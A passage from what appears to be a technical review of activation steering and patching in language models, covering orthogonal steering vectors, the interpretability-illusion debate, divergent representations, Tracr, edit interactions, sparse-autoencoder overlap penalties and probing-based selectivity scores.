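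To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at their middle layers. They computed difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each. Then they added random orthogonal vectors to each steering vector and had other language models score the trait in the answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

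With ten random vectors per trait, the average Cohen's d was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and no trait exceeded 0.19. With 50 random vectors, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three of the ten averages were above the threshold. In a test with several kinds of prompt, some values for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. The researchers attribute these high values to noisy scoring, but Cohen's d is divided by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores should normally make it smaller.

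The random vectors in these tests always had length 1, regardless of the steering vector's length. If the steering vector was much longer, adding a random vector to it hardly changed the edit.

Another test used orthogonal vectors of the same length as the steering vector and compared the raw scores of all possible next tokens. The table shows the average distance between the two lists of scores.

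| Trait | Qwen, adding v | Qwen, then adding an orthogonal vector | Llama, adding v | Llama, then adding an orthogonal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

In Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector moved the scores about as much as the steering vector had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the later layers ignore the orthogonal vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding an orthogonal vector had only 0.47 to 0.73 times the effect of replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length is a change √2 times as long as adding one, so we'd expect a ratio of about 0.71 if all directions had equally large effects. Qwen's ratios were all between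 0.67 and 0.73.

The researchers also compared difference-in-means vectors with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores were similar. Even for sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, Cohen's d between their scores was only 0.19. This may mean that neither vector changed sentiment much. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is also arbitrary, so the method could equally have returned the opposite vector.

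Still, a steering vector can't be identified from its effect on a single trait, even if every activation direction affects the later layers. Adding any vector orthogonal to the trait's sensitivity direction changes the steering vector without changing its effect on the trait. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, this leaves 4,095 dimensions of possible additions. Two vectors that make text equally formal may therefore have very different side effects. Measuring more outputs narrows the choice, because the added vector must then be orthogonal to all their sensitivity directions.

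Venkatesh and Kurapath also tried to estimate how many directions don't affect the later layers. They counted the dimensions along which activations varied noticeably across 200 prompts, and found 57 to 63 of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. But the count had to be low, because 200 activations can span at most 200 dimensions. Editing activations along a direction in which they vary little may also have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions in which activations vary little are the ones that don't affect the later layers.

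### How a patch can use a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can combine two directions, neither of which normally carries a feature to the output, and still change the answer as if it had changed the feature. The first, called disconnected, varies with the feature but does not affect later layers. The second, called dormant, stays the same on ordinary inputs, but changing it affects the output.

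Their smallest example is a network with three neurons. It takes a number x, computes

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in values from a run where the input was 5. The activation (1, 0, 1) then receives values from (5, 0, 5):

| What the patch copies | Patched activation | Output |
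|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output exactly as copying the third neuron would, even though it doesn't change the third neuron. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so their coordinates along this direction differ by 4/√2, and the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation. The coordinates differ only because the first neuron does, but the patch also adds 2 to the second neuron, which raises the output by 4.

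Copying both neurons' values from the other run has no effect, even though the plane they span contains the direction along which patching had an effect. The full patch sets the second neuron to its value in the other run, which is 0. So patching along one direction can have a large effect even when patching the whole subspace that contains it has none.

The same thing can happen in any patch. Split the patched direction into v = n + r, where the next weight matrix W ignores n and reads r. If Δ is the difference between the two activations, the patch changes the output of W by

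Wv(vᵀΔ) = Wr(nᵀΔ + rᵀΔ)

The term Wr(nᵀΔ) measures a difference along n and applies it along r. It arises even though n and r are orthogonal and W is linear.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the indirect object. They swapped the order of the two names at the start of the prompt, changing "Then, Mary and John went to the store" to "Then, John and Mary went to the store". The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that reduces the name mover heads' attention to the position of the repeated name. Patching this signal from one prompt into the other should make the model answer with the repeated name.

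They searched for such a patch at the last token, both in the neurons of layer 8's MLP and in the residual stream after that layer. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace whose patching makes the model behave as if a chosen feature had changed, and limited the search to a single direction. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so its output weights map at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' space to zero.

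The table shows how much each patch lowered the log-odds of the right name, as a percentage of their original value. A value above 100% means that the log-odds favor the wrong name on average.

| What the patch copies | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that is read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 14% |

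In the MLP, copying one direction had a substantial effect, but copying all the neurons slightly improved the answer. The direction's effect depended mostly on the part of it that the output weights map to zero. Every subspace of the residual stream affects something later in the model, so the comparable part there is the part that does not affect the queries of the three name movers. The stream direction worked almost as well without that part. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention, which is a sensitivity direction.

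Overfitting does not explain the result in the MLP, because the researchers tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't contain a trained mechanism for the task.

They therefore expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons respond to the stream, so their activations will usually vary with the signal along some direction that the output weights ignore. The output weights can write in any direction of the stream, so some combination of neurons can also reproduce the signal. A search can combine these two directions even if the model doesn't use the MLP for the task.

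A similar patch in the larger GPT-2 XL could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patch stopped working when the researchers removed the ignored part or copied the whole MLP activation. This may explain the earlier finding that ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by ablating a component along one suitably scaled vector. This ablation also failed almost completely without the ignored part.

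The MLP might instead carry the signal in two subspaces whose effects cancel. In the three-neuron network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, so patching both leaves the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this possibility in every case and have no exact definition of a true explanation. But they think it unlikely that features would cancel almost perfectly in so many layers, particularly since the patching effect also appears with random weights.

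### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that the effect occurs but regard it as a fact about how the network represents information. Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful representation will usually have a component in those directions.

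To show this, they apply the test to the third neuron of the small network, which plainly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with the whole direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with only the second part changes it to 1.8, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

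The output of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. The original test patches along the line that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1 and gives an output of 5. The third neuron then passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This network's output depends on only one direction in the activations, (0, 2, 1), so the readable parts of both candidates lie on the same line. Without rescaling, both fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. The example therefore shows that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, not that it rejects good directions in general.

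In GPT-2, the output weights read 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different directions. But if removing the ignored part also removes the effect, that is not conclusive by itself, for the reason Wu and colleagues give. The failure of the full MLP patch and the success with random weights are better evidence that the MLP does not normally carry the signal.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 75% for the direction in the residual stream, and they consider this a null result. They point out that log-odds can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log-odds fall by half. But in this experiment the log-odds started at about 3.5, so a 47% fall would cut the odds from 33 to 1 to about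 6.5 to 1, which is a real effect even though the answer usually stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model output "Rome" on one prompt need not represent the location of anything. Wu and colleagues argue that a search should train on many examples and test on others. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of the search method, co-wrote both that version and the reply.

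The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, and the direction in the MLP did so in 4%. They disagree mostly about whether a subspace that can control a behaviour when patched counts as part of the explanation for it. A successful patch isn't enough to show what the model does on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no information at that token position can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to and read from the direction.

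### Activations the model would not produce

A patch along a dormant direction moves the activation along that direction to a value that ordinary inputs never produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often edits produce such activations and when they matter.

Mixing coordinates from two natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates is always safe only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is natural. The only convex shapes with this property are boxes aligned with the axes.

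They also measured the distance between natural and edited activations in language models for three methods: adding a difference in means, distributed alignment search, and replacing activations with their reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features). With all three methods, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than natural activations were from one another.

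An unnatural activation need not invalidate an experiment. If the later layers ignore the unnatural part, it has no effect on the output. A patch that changes a coordinate from 3 to 1 is also harmless if a later layer uses only the coordinate's sign, even if the new activation combines values that never occur together. Whether a deviation is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect the final answer may still alter a layer in between, which matters to someone studying that layer.

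Other deviations activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. Their example is a small network with three ReLU units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B activations makes the network answer A both times:

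| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the first B, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is off for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the edit showed how the network recognises class A.

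The hidden unit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which unit 3 and a signal from the context both promote. Without the edit, the network chooses C only if the context signal is above 1.25. With the edit, a signal above 0.75 is enough for the first B. Tests with weaker signals would not reveal the change.

These networks were built to show what can happen, so they don't show how often it happens in language models. Grant and colleagues' measurements show that unnatural activations are common, but not how many activate hidden pathways.

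### Keeping patched activations close to natural ones

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search. For example, if a patch should produce an activation in which one variable is 2 and another is 5, they average natural activations from inputs where the variables have those values. The penalty applies when the patched activation is far from this average or points in a different direction.

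In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing how often the patches had the intended effect. The researchers then tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces representing the variables, using artificial activations with ten classes arranged on a grid. The distance from the natural distribution fell from 0.032 with the ordinary search to 0.007 with the new version, and accuracy was about 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively. The new version was also more accurate when they fitted the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across these runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the second group.

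The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values. The language-model dataset contained few of these, so the researchers had to generate more. An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. In the network with three ReLU units, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which turns every unit off, and the network does not output A.

A smaller deviation also does not guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. In the same network, the input to unit 3 is exactly zero for both class A activations, so even a tiny deviation in the wrong direction would turn the unit on.

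## When separate edits stay separate

Two edits cannot interact if no later operation combines what they change. Edits that interact strongly at full strength barely interact when both are weak. Researchers have also trained a model to keep its features further apart and tried to choose edits that disturb other features as little as possible.

### Separate readers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others and reserved for it in every layer. Each operation reads only the subspaces of its inputs and writes only to the subspace of its output. Operations on a single token become MLPs, and operations that combine tokens become attention heads.

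One of their programs computes, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

An MLP computes the first line, writing 1 if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head computes the other two. It attends equally to every position up to the current one and averages is_x over them. On the text "x a c x", the variables take these values:

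| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose we edit the stream between the MLP and the attention head. Changing is_x to 1 at "a" raises the last output by 1/4, and so does changing it at "c". Making both changes raises it by 1/2, so they don't interact. Changing the part of the stream that encodes a token's letter has no effect, because no later operation reads it. The same change before the MLP could alter is_x, even though the two variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. So whether edits stay separate in these models depends on which operations read each subspace and when, not just on whether the subspaces are orthogonal.

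Two edits can interact even here if one operation reads both variables. Suppose A's edit changes the last token's position from 3 to 0, so that the head attends only to the first and last tokens from there, and B's edit changes is_x to 1 at "a". The last output is 1/2 with neither edit, 1 with only A's, 3/4 with only B's and 1 with both, so the interaction is −1/4. B's edit has no effect on this output when A's edit is also made, because the head no longer attends to "a".

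Patching this program from one text to another would not produce that interaction, because the positions are the same in both texts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar lack of interaction in 99 of the 129 compiled Tracr programs they tested. In those 99, the interaction between every patched component and its bypass was below 0.00001 for every pair of inputs.

In the other 30 programs, some operation, such as a comparison of two counts, reads both the patched component's output and something else that differs between the two inputs. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a text has more opening brackets than closing ones. The clean text has three opening and one closing, and the corrupted text has two of each. Switching either count alone to its corrupted value leaves the output at 1, but switching both changes it to 0, so the interaction is −1. Even in these 30 programs, the interaction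 was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

Tracr models also avoid some of the mixing found in ordinary transformers, because they have no normalization layers and each attention head either selects a position or ignores it almost entirely. But they need a large residual stream. The program above uses 14 dimensions for a calculation simple enough to do mentally.

Lindner and colleagues then trained a projection that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions. Six dimensions were enough for the program to work about as well as before, but the variables no longer had orthogonal subspaces. In a version with eight dimensions, is_x shared part of its space with the dimension that marks the token "x", and the position variables overlapped with one another. Training a model to use its dimensions efficiently likewise favors letting variables share them. Measuring interactions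 in the compressed models would have shown how much of the separation remained, but neither group did this.

Some large edits in trained models act through nearly separate downstream components. When Gong and colleagues removed random sets of 11 heads from GPT-2 small, the joint effects were close to the sum of the separate effects.

### Small edits

A trained model offers no guarantee of separate readers, but weakening both edits shrinks their interaction faster than their separate effects, as the curvature formula implies. For example, let

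F = h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂

and start at h = 0, with A's edit along the first axis and B's along the second:

| Strength of both edits | A's effect | B's effect | Interaction | Interaction as a share of A's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |

To first order, weakening an edit shrinks its intended effect and its cross-effects by the same factor, so the edit does not become more selective. If steering towards conciseness lowers expertise by half a point for every point of conciseness gained, that ratio stays the same at any strength where the first-order approximation holds.

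Using many weak edits instead of a few strong ones doesn't avoid interactions either. Suppose ten edits of strength 0.1 each have an effect of 0.1, and every pair interacts as in the table. The separate effects add up to 1, but the 45 pairs contribute another 0.45. With a hundred edits of strength 0.01, the pairs contribute 0.495.

The sooner the model's response departs from a straight line as edits get stronger, the weaker the edits must be for their effects to stay separate. In the experiment with 67 behaviours, a curve explained only slightly more of the effects than a straight line did, at strengths that kept the text coherent.

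Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested a linear model of how an edit travels through the layers. They steered three sizes of GPT-2 at the last token, one layer at a time, along directions for concepts such as toxicity and irony. For each prompt, they estimated how a small change passes from one layer to the next, keeping only 32 dimensions, and used this to predict how much an edit at each layer would change the concept's final score. The average rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across layers was about 0.77 in GPT-2 small, 0.81 in GPT-2 medium and 0.995 in GPT-2 large.

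These figures show that small edits act through few dimensions, at least in the largest of the three models. They provide little evidence about interactions, because the method used to measure the real changes cancels second-order curvature. The researchers added an edit in one run, subtracted it in another, and divided the difference in scores by twice the edit's strength. If the score is x + x², for example, moving x from 0 to 0.1 gives 0.11 and moving it to −0.1 gives −0.09. The difference divided by 0.2 is exactly 1, the same as if the score were just x. The correlations were also stable over a range of strengths, but because of this cancellation, they could be stable even with strong second-order curvature.

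The researchers also steered at several layers at once, making the strength at each layer proportional to its predicted effect. In GPT-2 large, no other schedule they tried needed less energy (the sum of the squared strengths) to reach a given change in the score. Equal strength at every layer often needed two to five times as much. Their method assumes that the effects at different layers add, but the experiment didn't test this. They adjusted the overall strength on the real model until the score reached the target, so an interaction between layers would only have changed the strength required.

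If a layer has the same Jacobian before and after B's edit, a small edit for A has the same effect on that layer's output either way. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compared Jacobians within each layer of several language models, at activations that arise in ordinary use, and found that they were strongly correlated. Edits can still interact, because the Jacobians were not identical and their differences can build up over many layers.

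Skifstad and colleagues use the result to plan edits at every layer. They approximate each layer by its Jacobian at an average activation and calculate how strongly to push there to bring a concept to a target level. As the model runs, they measure the concept at each layer and adjust the push. The method steered the model well on tasks such as reducing toxicity. But the adjustment also corrects errors in the linear approximation, so this success does not show how accurate the approximation was.

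None of these experiments measured how the interaction between two steering edits changes with their strength. A simple test would be to repeat the four runs with both edits at half strength. If the edits are in the small-edit range, the interaction should fall to about a quarter of its full-strength size.

### Training features to overlap less

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for independent refusal directions without changing the model. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, instead trained the model around a set of features with less overlap.

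They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the full list of features is called a dictionary. An encoder gives every feature a strength, the autoencoder keeps only the strongest features, and a decoder adds up their directions, each multiplied by its strength. If two features are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), strengths of 2 and 1 produce the activation (2.6, 0.8). Researchers can often describe a feature in words, such as "the name Mike", by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

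Miller and colleagues started with an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that had a dictionary of 65,536 features and kept 20 active at a time. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions. They trained the autoencoder further on mathematics problems, with a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared dot products between different features. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 so that all information passed through it, and adapted the rest of the model to it. They did this for λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

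Their theorem explains why less overlap should help. It assumes that each activation is exactly a linear combination of features of length 1. The model reads each feature's strength by taking a dot product with the activation, so a change in one feature also shows up in any feature that overlaps with it. The strengths then determine the token scores linearly, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under these assumptions, if δ is the strength of an edit to one feature, then

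average error ≤ ½‖A‖² [baseline + δ²(d − 1)μ]

The error is the expected squared distance between the probabilities the model produces and those a perfectly isolated edit would produce, averaged over which feature is edited. The matrix A maps feature strengths to scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The baseline is the misreading present before the edit, d is the number of features, and μ is the average squared cosine between two different features.

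The theorem assumes no nonlinear layers between the edit and the softmax, so it leaves out most of the mixing discussed so far. Its bound also can't become small for a dictionary of this size. This many directions cannot all be orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions, and the Welch bound, a standard inequality that the researchers quote, implies that (d − 1)μ is at least d/2,304 − 1, or about 27. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, so the theorem's bound is informative only for edits that change the token scores by less than about 0.4 in total. A real autoencoder may do better than the bound suggests, because keeping only the strongest features should remove much of the small overlap that the theorem counts.

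To test how the penalty affects edits, the researchers found 12 features for men's names and chose 30 word problems about men. In each problem, they switched off the feature for the man's name and switched on the feature for another man's name. With no penalty, the model used the new name in 62.2% of its answers. The rate rose with each increase in the penalty and reached 74.9% at the highest. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

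The correct-name rate measures whether an edit has its intended effect, but not whether it changes anything else. Two other metrics come closer to measuring separation. One is the share of the original answer's tokens that also appear, in the same order, in the edited answer. The other is how much the mix of active features differs between the two answers.

| Penalty λ | Original text kept (higher is better) | Difference in features (lower is better) |
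|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The highest penalty gave slightly better results than no penalty, but both smaller penalties gave worse results than no penalty. If less overlap steadily reduced side effects, the results should have improved with each increase in the penalty.

The stable accuracy is also weak evidence of separation because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name has no bearing on the arithmetic. In one problem, a man named Mike writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, which comes to 624 pages a year. When the researchers replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman and still answered 624. A harder test would change something the calculation uses, such as the number of friends, and check that the model changed only the steps that depend on it.

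Repeating the experiment with animals and places gave mixed results. With animals, the share of text kept rose from 0.761 without a penalty to 0.819 with the highest penalty, but the correct-animal rate hardly changed, from 90.6% to 93.4%. With places, the difference in features fell from 0.236 to 0.182, while the share of text kept stayed about the same. In Llama 3.2 1B, the correct-name rate again rose with the penalty. Gemma used only about two thirds as many features with the highest penalty as without one, so some of the improvement may come from fewer features rather than less overlap among them.

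### Choosing edits by their expected side effects

A researcher who can't retrain the model can still choose among edits that have the same intended effect. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the edited activation that has a chosen cosine with the target direction, keeps its original length and changes other features as little as possible. They define collateral damage as the average of (fᵀe)² over the other features f, where e is the total change to the activation.

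Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so they use ordinary activations in their place. The cost becomes

eᵀΣe

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This is the average squared dot product between the edit and an ordinary activation. Suppose

Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

and we want to raise the first coordinate by 1, ignoring the condition on length. The edit (1, 0) costs 1, while (1, −0.5) costs only 0.75, the lowest possible. The first coordinate usually rises and falls with the second in this example, so raising it alone also increases the dot product with many ordinary activations. The condition on length makes the real problem harder, and the researchers solve it by gradient descent. If every direction is equally costly, the solution is a plain rotation of the activation towards the target.

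To test whether the cost tracks performance, they steered Qwen2.5-14B at various strengths, using both their method and ordinary addition. On each of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy was lower when the cost was higher, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. But stronger edits usually have a higher cost and do more harm, so the length of the edit alone might have predicted accuracy just as well.

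Plain rotation is a better comparison for testing the weighting, because both methods keep the activation's length and aim for the same cosine. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests. Compared with rotation, their method changed the compliance rate by between −0.7 and +2.1 percentage points and average accuracy by at most 0.33 points, or about two questions in 600. Its much larger advantage over adding a vector, up to 20% in accuracy at the same compliance rate, therefore seems to come mainly from features it shares with rotation. For example, neither method lengthens the activation, so normalization doesn't shrink everything else in it.

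The weighting may help so little because Σ describes where ordinary activations lie, not which changes affect later layers. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the dormant second neuron is zero on every ordinary input. Changing it therefore adds nothing to the Σ-weighted penalty, although raising it by 1 raises the output by 2. Minimising this penalty can push an edit towards such directions.

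The same method works with other weightings. One could replace the features with the sensitivity directions g of the behaviours to be protected. The penalty would then be the average of (gᵀe)² over those behaviours, which is, to first order, their average squared cross-effect. This would require computing a new gradient for every protected behaviour on each prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues did not try it.

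## Judging an edit by its place or by its effects

There are at least three ways to judge whether an edit for one behaviour is separate from another behaviour. One can judge by place, checking how far the two edited subspaces overlap; by later representations, checking whether the other behaviour's feature survives as the activation passes through the model; or by outputs, checking which behaviours change. The same pair of edits can count as separate by one standard but not by another.

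### One pair of edits, three verdicts

Suppose researchers make one edit for behaviour A and another for behaviour B, and measure how much each score changes:

| | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Edit B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both edits | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.5 |

The self-effects are 1.0 and 0.9, but the cross-effects are very unequal. Edit A changes B by 0.6, while edit B changes A by only 0.1. Edit B can therefore be used to change B with little effect on A, but using edit A to change A also changes B by more than half as much. The two edits' effects on A add up, but their effects on B have an interaction of 0.5.

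The interaction matters if the researchers try to change A alone by adding edit B in reverse to cancel the cross-effect. Based on the separate effects, they would choose a strength of −0.67, because 0.6 − 0.67 × 0.9 is about zero. But if the interaction is proportional to both strengths, it lowers B by another 0.33, and the right strength is about −0.43.

A very simple network produces this table. Let edit A be (1, 0) and edit B be (0, 1), start from an activation of zero, and let the scores be

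A = h₁ + 0.1h₂

B = 0.6h₁ + 0.9h₂ + 0.5h₁h₂

The edits are orthogonal, so they are separate when judged by place. If the layers before the final scores don't change h₁ or h₂, edit A doesn't change h₂ in those layers either, and a probe for h₂ would find B's feature intact. Edit A's effect on B appears only in the outputs.

### What overlap can establish

Overlap takes little compute to measure. It depends only on the two subspaces, so researchers can check it before deployment, and the result doesn't depend on test prompts or a judge. This is an advantage when there are many edits. Ten edits have 45 pairwise overlaps to compute, but 1,023 possible combinations to test on outputs. A large overlap is also a sign that the edits interfere before any later layer runs.

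The main objection to judging an edit by its place is that overlap ignores how later layers use the activations, which is why similarity scores predicted so little of the 67-behaviour matrix. Researchers could instead compare an edit with the other behaviour's sensitivity direction, rather than with the other edit. That works for small edits, but the sensitivity direction varies with the prompt, so the comparison would depend on the test prompts. Overlap was attractive because it doesn't.

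### Whether the other feature survives

To judge an edit by later representations, researchers need a way to measure whether a feature is still present in them. Wollschläger and colleagues used the cosine between the activation and a known direction. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two more general scores, based on probes trained separately from the edit. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target feature, and selectivity is how little it changes another feature.

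They tested the scores on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy". The target feature is whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other feature is whether the noun just before the blank, "keys", is singular or plural. If an edit is meant to make the subject plural and a probe then gives a 90% probability that it is, completeness is 0.9. If the edit also lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 points out of a possible 80, selectivity is 0.75.

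The table shows the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave the best balance of the two scores.

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Move the activation across linear probes' boundaries (one method) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Change the activation until a nonlinear probe changes its answer (three methods) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Remove a linear subspace (two methods) | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.78 |

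Making an edit strong enough to be complete generally made it less selective. The ranking of the methods also depended on the layer, and the nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9. The low completeness of the removal methods may be partly a measurement problem. After a perfect removal, the probe should give singular and plural equal probability, but the probes were never trained on activations that encode neither, because the subject of an English sentence is always one or the other.

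These scores don't measure an edit's effects in later layers, because Canby and colleagues apply the probes to the edited activation itself. With a linear probe, any edit orthogonal to the directions the probe uses would have perfect selectivity, whatever its effects in later layers. To measure those effects, researchers would have to continue the forward pass from the edited activation and apply probes at later layers too. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of scores on Llama-3-8B.

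Self-repair can keep some changes from showing in the outputs, which is a reason to look inside the model. But a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use, or miss information in a form that the probe can't read. A feature can also survive intact while the behaviour that depends on it changes, as the two-entry example shows.

### Testing outputs

Users encounter a model's outputs, so a claim that an edit is safe to use has to be tested on those outputs. But the results depend on the prompts, the judge and the strength of the edit. Ong and colleagues, for example, leave edits strong enough to degrade the text out of their matrix. One reply is that cross-effects themselves vary with the prompt and the strength, and a single overlap score hides this. Testing with varied prompts, several strengths and more than one judge helps, although no test can cover every prompt that users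 will write.

Self-repair is a harder problem, because a second edit could remove the backup that hid the first edit's damage. Researchers can guard against this by testing edits in the combinations they plan to use.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether a patch can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. In one example, the researchers patch part of the activation for "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". If the patch is meant to change only the continent, the model should now give Paris's continent as Asia but still give its language as French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the others stay the same.

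The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations.

| Patch | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
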